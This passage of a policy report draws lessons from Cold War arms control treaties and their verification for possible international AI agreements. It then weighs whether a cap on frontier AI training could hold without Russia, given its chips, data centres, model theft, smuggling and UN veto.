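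The parties to the 1963 test ban treaty have complied with it well. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no clear, prominent violation of any nuclear test ban, although the Vela incident, a flash recorded by an American satellite in 1979, may have been a secret test. But the treaty reduced fallout far more than it slowed the arms race, and the United States conducted more tests after 1963 than before.

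### Missiles and warships, 1972

Richard Nixon arrived in Moscow in May 1972, two weeks after ordering American forces to mine the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. He and Leonid Brezhnev still signed two agreements on strategic weapons.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences. Each side feared that a nationwide defence of the other's territory would weaken its ability to retaliate, and each would have built more missiles to get through. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The second agreement, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States could have 1,054 launchers on land and 710 at sea, while the Soviet Union could have 1,618 on land and 950 at sea. The Americans accepted fewer launchers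 because they had more bombers and more warheads.

Baker notes that Moscow rejected inspections as a cover for espionage, so the two sides relied on national technical means (their own satellites and sensors) and promised not to interfere with each other's. Satellite images showed how many silos there were, but not how many warheads each missile carried. In 1970, during the talks, the United States began deploying a missile with three warheads that could each hit a different target. SALT I did not limit such missiles, so both countries could add thousands of warheads without violating it.

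In 1983 American satellites caught a violation of the ABM Treaty, a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government did not admit the breach until 1989. The United States ended the treaty in 2002 by withdrawing to build missile defences. The Soviet Union had warned that a US withdrawal would be grounds for leaving START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. Russia stayed in START anyway and negotiated another treaty in 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, but it abandoned START II, which had never taken effect.

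The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement during the same summit. Their ships had been shadowing each other at close range, and in 1967 American and Soviet destroyers collided in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. Each navy feared that a reckless captain could start a battle. The agreement required captains to keep clear of one another and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. It did not limit the size of the fleets. Violations were easy to detect because the crew at risk saw them. Officers passed complaints through naval attachés and reviewed them at regular meetings, and serious incidents became rarer.

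### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because they added little to a nuclear arsenal and could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on the same scale. The convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile them, but it does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

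The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the mid-1970s it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Biopreparat and its military counterparts together employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Some of its scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

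This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI, because biology is also dual-use. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and the building looks the same in a satellite photograph either way. The precedent also weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers. If each insider independently had even a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, a programme with thousands of staff would almost certainly leak. This one kept its main secrets for about 15 years. The security services watched the staff, and most staff knew only their own part of the work, so their chances of speaking out were not independent.

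### Two treaties with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and New START of 2010 were far more intrusive. The table's INF inspection figures come from a speech by the American envoy Steven Steiner, in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), and its New START totals come from a legal survey, *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

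| | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | December 1987 | April 2010 |
| Limit on each side | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not |
| Short-notice inspections each side could make per year | 20, later 15, then 10 | 18 |
| Inspections by all parties | 851 by May 2001 | 328 by February 2023 |
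| Resident inspectors | At one missile plant in each country | None |
| Last inspections | May 2001, as planned | March 2020, before a pandemic pause that became permanent |
| End | American withdrawal in 2019 | Expiry in February 2026 |

West European governments feared the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads, while Moscow feared the American Pershing II in West Germany, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Soviet negotiators walked out of talks in November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive, and did not return until 1985. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001).

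Inspectors watched the destruction. The Americans alone carried out 115 inspections in the first 90 days. Some of the sites were on the territory of allies, from East Germany to Britain, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), so those countries had to admit inspectors too. An agreement on AI would likewise need third countries to admit inspectors if companies kept their chips there. Both sides kept checking even when relations were at their best, and by June 1994 each had used all 105 short-notice inspections the treaty had allowed it up to then, FAS reports.

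In 2014, 13 years after the last inspection, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it and complained about American missile-defence launchers in Eastern Europe. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring, mostly by satellites and other national means, had been good enough to detect the violation. But Russia did not return to compliance, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Some American officials welcomed the freedom to match China's missiles, which the treaty had never limited.

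### How New START ended

New START inspectors could pick a missile at short notice and count its warheads, which satellites had been unable to do in 1972. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. The two sides carried out 328 inspections, almost exactly the full quota for the nine years before the pandemic. By February 2023 they had also exchanged 25,449 notifications about their weapons, nearly six a day.

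The treaty survived the invasion of Ukraine at first. In the spring of 2022 the two governments exchanged their regular data, and the United States declared 1,515 deployed warheads and Russia 1,474, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*. In August Washington asked to resume inspections, but Russia exempted all its facilities, saying visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. In November Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission four days before it was due to start. The United States declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023, and Putin announced the suspension the next month. By June Washington had stopped sending its own data and notifications.

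Under Moscow's reading of treaty law, Russia still had to observe New START's limits after suspending the treaty, but no longer had to allow inspections or share data, according to *End of New START* by VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the ceiling. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) judged that each side could probably still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers without inspections, but would grow less sure about warheads. This is roughly what happened. In January 2025 the State Department said that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but that it had "high confidence" there had been no large-scale breach, according to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026).

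On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's numerical limits for another year to avoid "sparking a new strategic arms race", according to Meduza's *Putin proposes extending only remaining U.S.–Russia nuclear treaty* (2025). Trump said in October that this sounded like a good idea, but in January he told an interviewer, "If it expires, it expires", according to NTI's *The End of New START*. Hours after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, he called it badly negotiated and asked for a new one, DW (2026) reported. Russia's offer did not include inspections, so the United States would have had to rely on its own satellites to count launchers and guess the number of warheads. Still, it would have given up little by accepting, because it could have ended the arrangement as soon as it saw Russia building more weapons.

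The two governments did restore a high-level link between their armed forces that day, after a gap of more than four years. The Kremlin also claimed that both saw a need for early arms talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). None had begun by December, as the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes. The Russian state outlet RT reported that Sergei Ryabkov saw no grounds for early disarmament talks among the three powers, even after the Shenzhen meeting.

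### What the successes had in common

Five conditions recur in the agreements that worked: both sides recognised a danger, each could see whether the other was complying, their forces were roughly equal, their leaders gained from signing, and their experts already knew one another. The ratings below are judgements, and historians could dispute several of them.

| Case | Shared danger | Visible compliance | Rough parity | Leaders gained | Experts in contact |
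|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Partly | No | No | Not Stalin | Barely |
| Hotline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| Partial Test Ban | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incidents at Sea | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Weakly | No | Unclear | Yes | Some |
| INF Treaty | Yes | With inspectors | Yes, overall | Yes | Yes |
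| New START | Yes | With inspectors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rivals can reach some arms control agreements without parity. In 1963 the United States had more than six times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, but the two still agreed on a hotline and a test ban. Neither agreement limited the size of either country's arsenal. Parity became important when they began to limit the number of weapons, because a cap on unequal forces either preserves the gap or makes one side cut more.

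States can sign an agreement even when nobody can verify compliance, but it may not last. States readily signed the Biological Weapons Convention, perhaps because a government that planned to cheat had little to fear from it.

The condition about leaders explains least, because any leader who signs a treaty presumably expects to gain something. It is more useful when we can identify what the leader gained and what they conceded in return. Nixon could run for re-election as a peacemaker, and Brezhnev won recognition as an equal. Barack Obama had to win Senate support for New START with a plan to spend an average of $8.5 billion a year on the nuclear weapons complex, and the treaty passed by 71 votes to 26. That budget has since grown to $20 billion a year, according to Liang and Kimball, so the concessions made for a modest cut in weapons included modernizing the arsenal.

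Expert contact takes time to produce results. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and agreed on the outline of a network of about 180 posts to detect nuclear tests. Governments never built it in that form, but when they returned to the subject in 1963, they already knew which explosions their instruments could detect.

### The agreements that never came

A list of successes cannot show what caused them. Suppose experts were in contact before eight of ten signed treaties, and also before 32 of 40 failed attempts. One attempt in five then succeeded whether or not the experts had been in contact, but someone who studied only the ten treaties might conclude that contact helped.

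Failed arms control efforts are easy to forget because they often leave no treaty. In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected Dwight Eisenhower's proposal that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the strategic arms talks by more than a year. The two countries signed SALT II in 1979, but Soviet troops then entered Afghanistan and the US Senate never ratified the treaty. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Arms Control Association says the five main nuclear powers have held a regular dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

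Voluntary pauses have failed as well. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with little warning, and the next month it exploded the largest bomb ever tested. A state can prepare its next tests during a pause, and an AI laboratory could use one to collect data and design its next training run.

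Liang and Kimball describe two more recent failures that are especially hard to explain with any list of conditions. Putin turned down Obama's 2013 proposal to cut arsenals by a further third, and wide-ranging talks in 2020 ended without agreement. The two countries had rough parity, working means of inspection and negotiators who knew each other well. But Moscow worried about American missile defences, and by 2020 Washington wanted China in the talks. So the conditions may make an agreement possible, but they do not guarantee one.

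### How AI compares

In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, McNamara (2024) sets out the cases for and against the nuclear analogy and argues that nuclear history is useful if governments look beyond arms racing to how rivals reduced risks. How well the analogy holds depends a good deal on which condition we look at.

Fallout from nuclear tests was measurable, came directly from the tests, and reached people in every country. The leaders who agreed to the test ban in 1963 had also just lived through the Cuban missile crisis, which could have killed them. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 frightened governments much less. Nuclear weapons are good for little except threats and war, whereas AI could bring better medicine and faster growth, so a government that limits it gives up something voters want. The great powers come closest to a shared fear over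 criminal hacking and runaway AI agents, and are furthest from one over human extinction.

Compliance is harder to verify for AI agreements than for nuclear ones. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, but nobody yet has an accepted way to show what harm an AI system might do before the harm occurs, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Research on reading a model's inner workings has not produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

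Chips can serve as a proxy for AI capability, much as launchers served as a proxy for warheads in 1972. Limits on either weaken when each chip or launcher can do more. A missile with three warheads tripled what one launcher could do. If developers need only a third as much computation each year as the year before to get the same result, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then better algorithms triple what a chip can do every year. A cap on chips would then weaken as much in one year as the cap on launchers did over a whole new generation of missiles.

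AI models are almost impossible to count. Under the INF Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of weapons, the Soviet Union crushed or burned missiles in front of American inspectors, but a laboratory could delete a model in front of inspectors and secretly keep a copy. An AI treaty based on the INF Treaty could therefore eliminate chips, but not models.

Arms controllers have experience with dual-use technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material, most of which is for power stations, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects it. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. Baker estimates that it spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, which is little compared with the cost of AI data centres. The original rules covered only declared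 sites, and inspectors repeatedly missed secret ones, including those in Iraq, Libya and Syria. Governments then strengthened the rules, and the newer version has had no known major failure, though few states have tested it.

This precedent is more encouraging about methods of checking compliance than about great powers' willingness to accept them, because the treaty places its strictest duties on states without nuclear weapons. Under a comparable AI agreement, the United States and China would have to accept checks on their most valuable industry like those the treaty requires only of other countries.

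That industry is also private, whereas governments owned the missiles and could order their officers to let inspectors in. McNamara notes that companies have a much larger role in AI safety, and that profit and safety may conflict. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, suggests that an agreement can still work when the industry is private. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, and the main American trade association supported ratification. But chemical companies gave up little because they did not want to sell nerve gas, while OpenAI or DeepSeek would be giving up its next product.

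The balance of power in AI in late 2026 looks more like the nuclear balance of 1963 than that of 1972. The United States claims a lead over China, and Russia is far behind both. If the earlier pattern holds, this gap should not prevent hotlines or bans on particular practices, but it will make caps harder to agree on. A leader can also risk a small first step. McNamara recommends graduated reciprocation, a Cold War idea in which one power makes a modest concession and invites the other to match it. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also held back. Publishing an American laboratory's rules for containing its AI agents could be a similar first step, since Washington would lose very little by it.

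AI experts in the United States and China, at least, are in contact with each other. But many of the people who understand frontier AI best work for competing companies, whereas most nuclear weapons scientists worked for governments. These AI experts may know what a safe limit would be and also own shares that would lose value if a government imposed it.

Speed may be the hardest difference to overcome. Diplomats took nearly a year to negotiate New START, and the deadline for meeting its limits came almost eight years after signature. That pace was tolerable because missiles stay in service for decades. Over a similar period, at the present rate of improvement in algorithms, the computation needed to train a given AI model would fall by a factor of more than 5,000. An AI agreement would need to let an agreed body revise its limits every few months, a power that no nuclear treaty gave to anyone.

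Baker is more optimistic, at least about verification. He argues that, with preparation, the main problems of checking large AI training runs would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed. States have disclosed the locations of nuclear bases, for example, which are probably more sensitive than those of data centres. The preparation is substantial, because engineers would have to develop ways of checking chips that protect their users' secrets, and governments would have to start with a limited system that they could expand quickly. History supports starting with a limited system, since the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. American and Soviet inspectors gained experience with intermediate-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones. However, Baker deliberately leaves aside whether governments would want a treaty.

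### Two readings of the record

Optimists take from this history that hostile powers can cooperate. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Nixon and Brezhnev signed arms control agreements during the Vietnam War, and American and Russian officials exchanged warhead counts while Russian troops were advancing on Kyiv or had only just pulled back. So, they argue, a dispute over chip exports should not stop Washington and Beijing from talking about runaway AI agents.

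Negotiations mostly stopped during the worst crises, as in 1968, 1979 and 1983, and agreements came after the crises had passed. Arrangements that already existed were more durable. The hotline and the naval agreement lasted through every crisis of the later Cold War, and New START's data exchange continued for about a year after the invasion of Ukraine. An AI incident channel is therefore much more likely to work in a crisis if officials already use it routinely.

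Sceptics say that the powers mainly limited what they could check or did not much want. They banned tests in the air but kept testing underground, and they froze launchers while adding warheads. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable in 1972, and Nixon had given up biological weapons before there was a convention. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 is an extreme case, with no verification of its own and a limit that formally applied for a single day. American intelligence expected Russia to comply anyway, because large arsenals are costly to maintain. Baker quotes an arms control expert who called the treaty "domestic political theater".

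Baker finds that the strongest inspection system of each type had no known major failure, but also that there were only a few known attempts to cheat it. Good inspection may have deterred cheating. This reading suggests another possible explanation, that the parties had little wish to cheat on limits they had chosen for their own convenience.

The INF Treaty is the best evidence against the sceptics. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, including 654 modern SS-20s. It also scrapped 239 SS-23s, by FAS's count, although its own specialists put that missile's range below the treaty's 500 km threshold. Soviet generals wanted to keep the missiles, but Mikhail Gorbachev overruled them because he needed calmer relations and lower military spending. Few leaders in his position would have gone as far. NTI reports that world stockpiles have fallen from about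 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. The end of the Cold War probably contributed as much to this decline as the treaties did.

On balance, the sceptics' reading fits more of the cases, and it leaves more room for agreement on AI than they usually admit. No government wants software to launch its nuclear weapons or its laboratories' AI agents to enter a rival's power grid without permission, so governments should be able to promise to prevent both, even where verification is poor. A cap on frontier training is much harder to agree because the United States and China both want the models it produces, and neither can easily see what the other is training. Limits on autonomous drones may be harder still, because the Russian army already uses them and a soldier could restore a banned targeting mode with a software update after an inspection.

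## Whether an agreement could hold without Russia

An agreement can hold without a country that lacks the means to do what the members have given up. Russia already flies autonomous drones and has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, so an agreement on either that excluded it would achieve little. An agreement on frontier AI could hold without Russia, because it has few of the chips needed for training and cannot make them itself.

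### Russia's chips, data centres and models

Russia publishes no count of its AI chips, so estimates have to start from sales and a few known machines. Russian customers spent about 60 billion roubles, or roughly $800 million, on AI servers in 2025, according to a director of the manufacturer Yadro cited in CNews' *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (2026). Another manufacturer, Fplus, put the figure at 30 to 40 billion. Even if the higher sum went entirely to chips, with none spent on other server parts or middlemen's markups, it would buy only about 26,000 of Nvidia's H100s at $30,000 each. By January 2026 the world had computing capacity equal to more than 15 million H100s, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by The Decoder (2026).

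The best-known Russian machines are three supercomputers that Yandex built to train AI. Their combined peak performance is about 70 petaflops, according to Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra*. That is equivalent to about 3,600 of Nvidia's A100 chips, or about 1,100 of the newer H100s. At 40 per cent of their rated speed for AI work, the three could perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, slightly less than DeepSeek-R1 took to train. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted the equivalent of 850,000 H100s in the United States and 110,000 in China, in a dataset that covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total.

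In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres, including the two that house its three supercomputers, and then a Sberbank AI centre and a site serving the social network VKontakte, according to The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*. Yandex has not said whether the supercomputers still work. The Russian opposition outlet T-Invariant thinks all three may be out of service, UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* reports, but nobody has confirmed it. The Yandex and Sberbank sites held about 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity, and full repairs could take six months, according to the Serbian paper Kurir's *Putinov veliki plan doživeo težak udarac*.

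Russia would be slow to replace foreign chips, because all AI servers assembled there run on them. Moscow's plans for 2030 aim at 65-nanometre chipmaking in one account and 28-nanometre in another, while the leaders already use 3-nanometre chips. Unofficial imports of AI servers fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, according to a supplier's figures in CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). The company that passed on these figures is looking for new suppliers and customers, so it has a reason to stress the shortage, but a decline is plausible.

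Estimates of Russian models' lag range from months to years. In September 2026 German Gref, the head of Sberbank, said Russian models were about six months behind Chinese models, which were another six months behind American ones, Kommersant reported. He blamed a lack of computing power and expected the gap to persist. Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* puts the lag at three to five years. In December 2025 the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate models' answers, according to Hindustan Times' *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*.

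These estimates may partly measure different things. By adapting a Chinese open-weight model, a developer can produce a model a few months behind the frontier, even if it would need years to create the original. The longer estimates are a better guide to what Russia could do if other countries stopped releasing models.

### Whether Russia could train a frontier model alone

At present, Russia very probably could not carry out a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which is probably well below the largest American runs. Such a run needs about 32,000 H100-class chips for 90 days, more chips than Russia could have bought with its entire 2025 spending on AI servers. The servers it did buy went to many banks, retailers, ministries and universities. Yandex's three supercomputers would have needed about seven years to complete the run.

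Electricity is a smaller obstacle. The training site would draw 45 MW, and Russia's data centres have a total capacity of about 1.8 GW, compared with 30.9 GW in China and 50.4 GW in the United States, according to *Rusko zaostáva v umelej inteligencii* on the Slovak site 24hod.sk. But connecting that much power in one place is difficult. Kurir reports that the Moscow region expected only 66 MW of new data-centre capacity in 2026, a third of the original plan. Putin has approved data centres in the coal regions of Kuzbass and Yakutia, possibly inside disused mines to protect them from drones, according to the Ukrainian outlet Glavcom, citing The New York Times. Mines would also hide construction from the satellites that a treaty might rely on.

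Whether Russia could break a limit on training runs depends on how low the limit is. A run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1,000 A100s running for 90 days, and Russia almost certainly has that many. Supporters of such a low limit would therefore need Russia to join, or would have to act against it as an outsider. A cap on today's largest runs could hold without Russia.

Better algorithms will shorten the time that an agreement could hold without Russia. If they keep improving at the present rate, in three years a training run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP will match a run that takes 10^26 FLOP today. Yandex's three machines, if repaired, could complete the smaller run in about 95 days.

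An outsider could unsettle the agreement even before catching up with its members. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may sometimes leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that it did not foresee. Finke thinks a likely trigger is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. If the agreement described this possibility and set out what members should do, they would find it harder to leave on those grounds.

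### How an outsider could undo the agreement

The easiest way around a limit on training is to use a model someone else has trained. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the United States and China stopped developing more capable models but did not restrict releases, open-weight developers could match the best closed models within months at that pace, and Russia could download the result. APT28, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, has already used the Chinese open-weight model Qwen, according to the British site KCSI. Such a freeze would still deprive Russia of better models later.

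Russian spies could also steal a closed model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a thief could copy in 22 hours over a 100-megabit connection. If the laboratory limited outgoing traffic from the servers holding the model to 1 megabit a second, copying it would take about three months. Running the stolen model would be easier. The Russian firm Delta Computers advertises a server with room for 20 Nvidia H200s, which together have enough memory for a model more than twice that size. An intelligence agency would not need the thousands of chips required to serve millions of users.

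An agreement to stop building new models would make theft more tempting, because a stolen model could stay near the frontier for years, rather than falling behind within months as it does in a race. Members would therefore have to protect their existing models better.

Hosting companies are another weak point. In 2025 the United States sanctioned three Russian ones, Zservers, Aeza Group and Media Land, for renting servers to cybercriminals and shielding them from complaints and the police. Similar companies could host a stolen model or one with its safeguards removed. A larger risk is that foreign developers would move forbidden training to Russia. Defence24 reports that Dmitriev, Putin's investment envoy, advertises Russian energy as the cheapest and most abundant in the world for AI. Few companies would put costly chips within range of Ukrainian drones now, but a ceasefire could change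 that. Members could prevent such a move by applying the agreement's rules to their companies wherever they operate, as well as to data centres on their own soil.

At the moment, Russian companies look for computing power abroad more often than foreign companies look for it in Russia. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the Russian campaign group Internet Protection Society, told The New Indian Express that many were probably trying to rent it in Europe after the October strikes. The countries that host the servers can watch for large training jobs and stop them, which is easier than inspecting a site in Siberia.

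The members have the most control over chips. Russia can buy advanced ones only from supply chains that run through the United States and its partners or through China. In May 2026 Gref said he hoped to run Sberbank's GigaChat on Chinese chips, Reuters (2026) reported. Sberbank would have to compete with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for Huawei's output, and Huawei aims to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. If Russia bought one in 25 of those, it would have 30,000, though the 950PR is better suited to running AI than to training it. China could block such a sale without Russia's agreement.

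Smuggling is harder to stop. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the computing power there. A flow to Russia one-twentieth as large would be enough for the 10^26 run. Smuggling on that scale would be less likely if China helped police the trade instead of benefiting from it.

Russia can also use its veto in the UN Security Council. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, although 13 of the 15 members voted to keep it. Eleven states then set up their own monitoring team without the UN's authority. If an AI agreement referred violations to the Council, Russia could block action on them too. But the United States and China also have vetoes, so the Council could not enforce a limit against either of them even if Russia agreed. They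 would have to enforce limits on each other, for example by withholding chips or resuming their own training. Russia's veto would matter mainly for UN sanctions against smaller states.

### France and China as nuclear outsiders

France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban, which they saw as an attempt by countries with large arsenals to keep others from catching up. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980, while France did so over the Pacific until 1974. Together they set off more than 60 atmospheric explosions after the treaty, spreading fallout well beyond their own territory. The two countries account for only about 7 per cent of the explosive power of all atmospheric tests, because the largest American and Soviet tests came before the ban.

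The three original members of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty never resumed nuclear testing in the atmosphere, so the treaty kept most of its value. France stopped atmospheric testing without joining. Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in 1973, and the next year France announced that it would move its tests underground. The court ruled that this public promise was binding.

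Members of an agreement may disagree about how hard to press a country outside it. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy sound out Khrushchev about joint action to stop the Chinese bomb, and Khrushchev showed no interest, though he was quarrelling with Beijing. Xi is on much better terms with Putin than Khrushchev was with Beijing, so China would probably not join Washington in threatening Russia, though it might quietly keep its chips for its own companies.

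France and China also stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 until 1992. France said it would behave as if it had joined, but in 1976 it agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium. It backed out two years later under American pressure. China did more damage. American officials concluded that it had given Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s. A Pakistani smuggling network later supplied Libya with a Chinese design, which Libya surrendered in 2004.

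The treaty survived these leaks, and most countries kept their promise not to build bombs. Still, countries outside it did more harm through what they passed on than by refusing to join. France helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, 17 years before it joined the treaty, so a country can accept export rules long before it joins the treaty itself. Similarly, Russia could refuse to join a cap but still promise not to host forbidden training or pass on stolen models.

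Russia is weaker than France or China was because it must import its chips, while they could make their own plutonium. But it is more dangerous as a supplier. Whoever received Chinese help still had to build factories and produce the material for a bomb, whereas a model file works as soon as someone has the computers to run it, and anyone who has the file can copy it for others.

### Who should join first

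The United States and China could begin an agreement with very few partners. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, or around 90 per cent together. The two already have an AI dialogue. Bringing in Russia would add disputes over sanctions and Ukraine, and possibly a third veto over the text. Three governments negotiated the 1963 test ban, and because they agreed on what they wanted to ban, the main negotiations took less than two weeks.

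The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the risk of waiting for everyone. It takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it, and 30 years later it is still not in force. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer had a better rule. It needed 11 ratifications from countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption, and it took effect within 16 months. Members then restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, which gave those countries a reason to join. An AI agreement could start once countries with 85 per cent of the world's AI computing power had ratified it. The United States and China would both have to ratify, but no other country could block it.

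The agreement's trade restrictions would put less pressure on Russia than on most other countries outside it, because sanctions already bar Russia from buying American chips. Members would have more influence if they offered Russia chips for sites that inspectors could monitor, though Western governments would probably refuse while the war in Ukraine continues.

Supporters of including Russia from the start point out that Moscow already objects to rules written by its rivals, and that changing a draft is easier than reopening a treaty. A treaty without Russia could also struggle in the US Senate, where it would need 67 votes and some senators might refuse to limit American AI while Russia's remained unrestricted. That objection would be weaker if the treaty set a cap that Russia had no means to exceed.

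The case for starting with the United States and China is stronger for frontier training. They could still show Russia the drafts and let it join later on the same terms. The next most useful members would be South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential memory, materials and machinery for chips. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but China would not accept it as a state party, so Taiwan would have to apply the rules through its own export controls. Countries that host large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, should come next, before Russia.

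Talks on nuclear command should include Russia from the start. Russia could also join a channel for reporting AI incidents early, because it could suffer an AI accident or be suspected of causing one. Russian military intelligence disguised its cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics to look like North Korea's work, and a similar operation could imitate runaway AI agents from an American laboratory. A direct line would let Russia report its own accidents and send details that others could check.

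An agreement to curb the misuse of AI could partly hold without Russia. American and Chinese developers can put safeguards on their models without Russian help, but only Russia can arrest hackers on its territory. In January 2022 it detained members of the ransomware gang REvil at Washington's request. It invaded Ukraine the next month, and that cooperation soon ended.

| Agreement | Is Russia needed? | Reason | What could change this |
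|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on frontier training | Dispensable for now | It has too few chips and depends on others for more | A much lower limit, better algorithms, large chip purchases or foreign developers moving there |
| Incident channel | Useful | The United States and China can warn each other without it, but it may be a victim, a source or a suspect | A serious accident that starts in Russia or hits it |
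| Nuclear command and control | Needed | It has more than 5,000 warheads, and nobody else can keep its promise for it | Nothing in the near future |
| Autonomous weapons | Needed | Its army already uses them, and its neighbours will not disarm alone | A ceasefire might make agreement easier, but Russia would still be needed |
| Cyber misuse | Needed to catch hackers, dispensable for guarding models | Criminals and state hackers work from its territory, but the leading models come from elsewhere | More capable open-weight models, which would make arrests more important than safeguards |
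| Biological misuse | Useful | Developers and companies that sell synthetic DNA can block many attempts without it, but not work in Russian laboratories | Open-weight models that give detailed help with making weapons |
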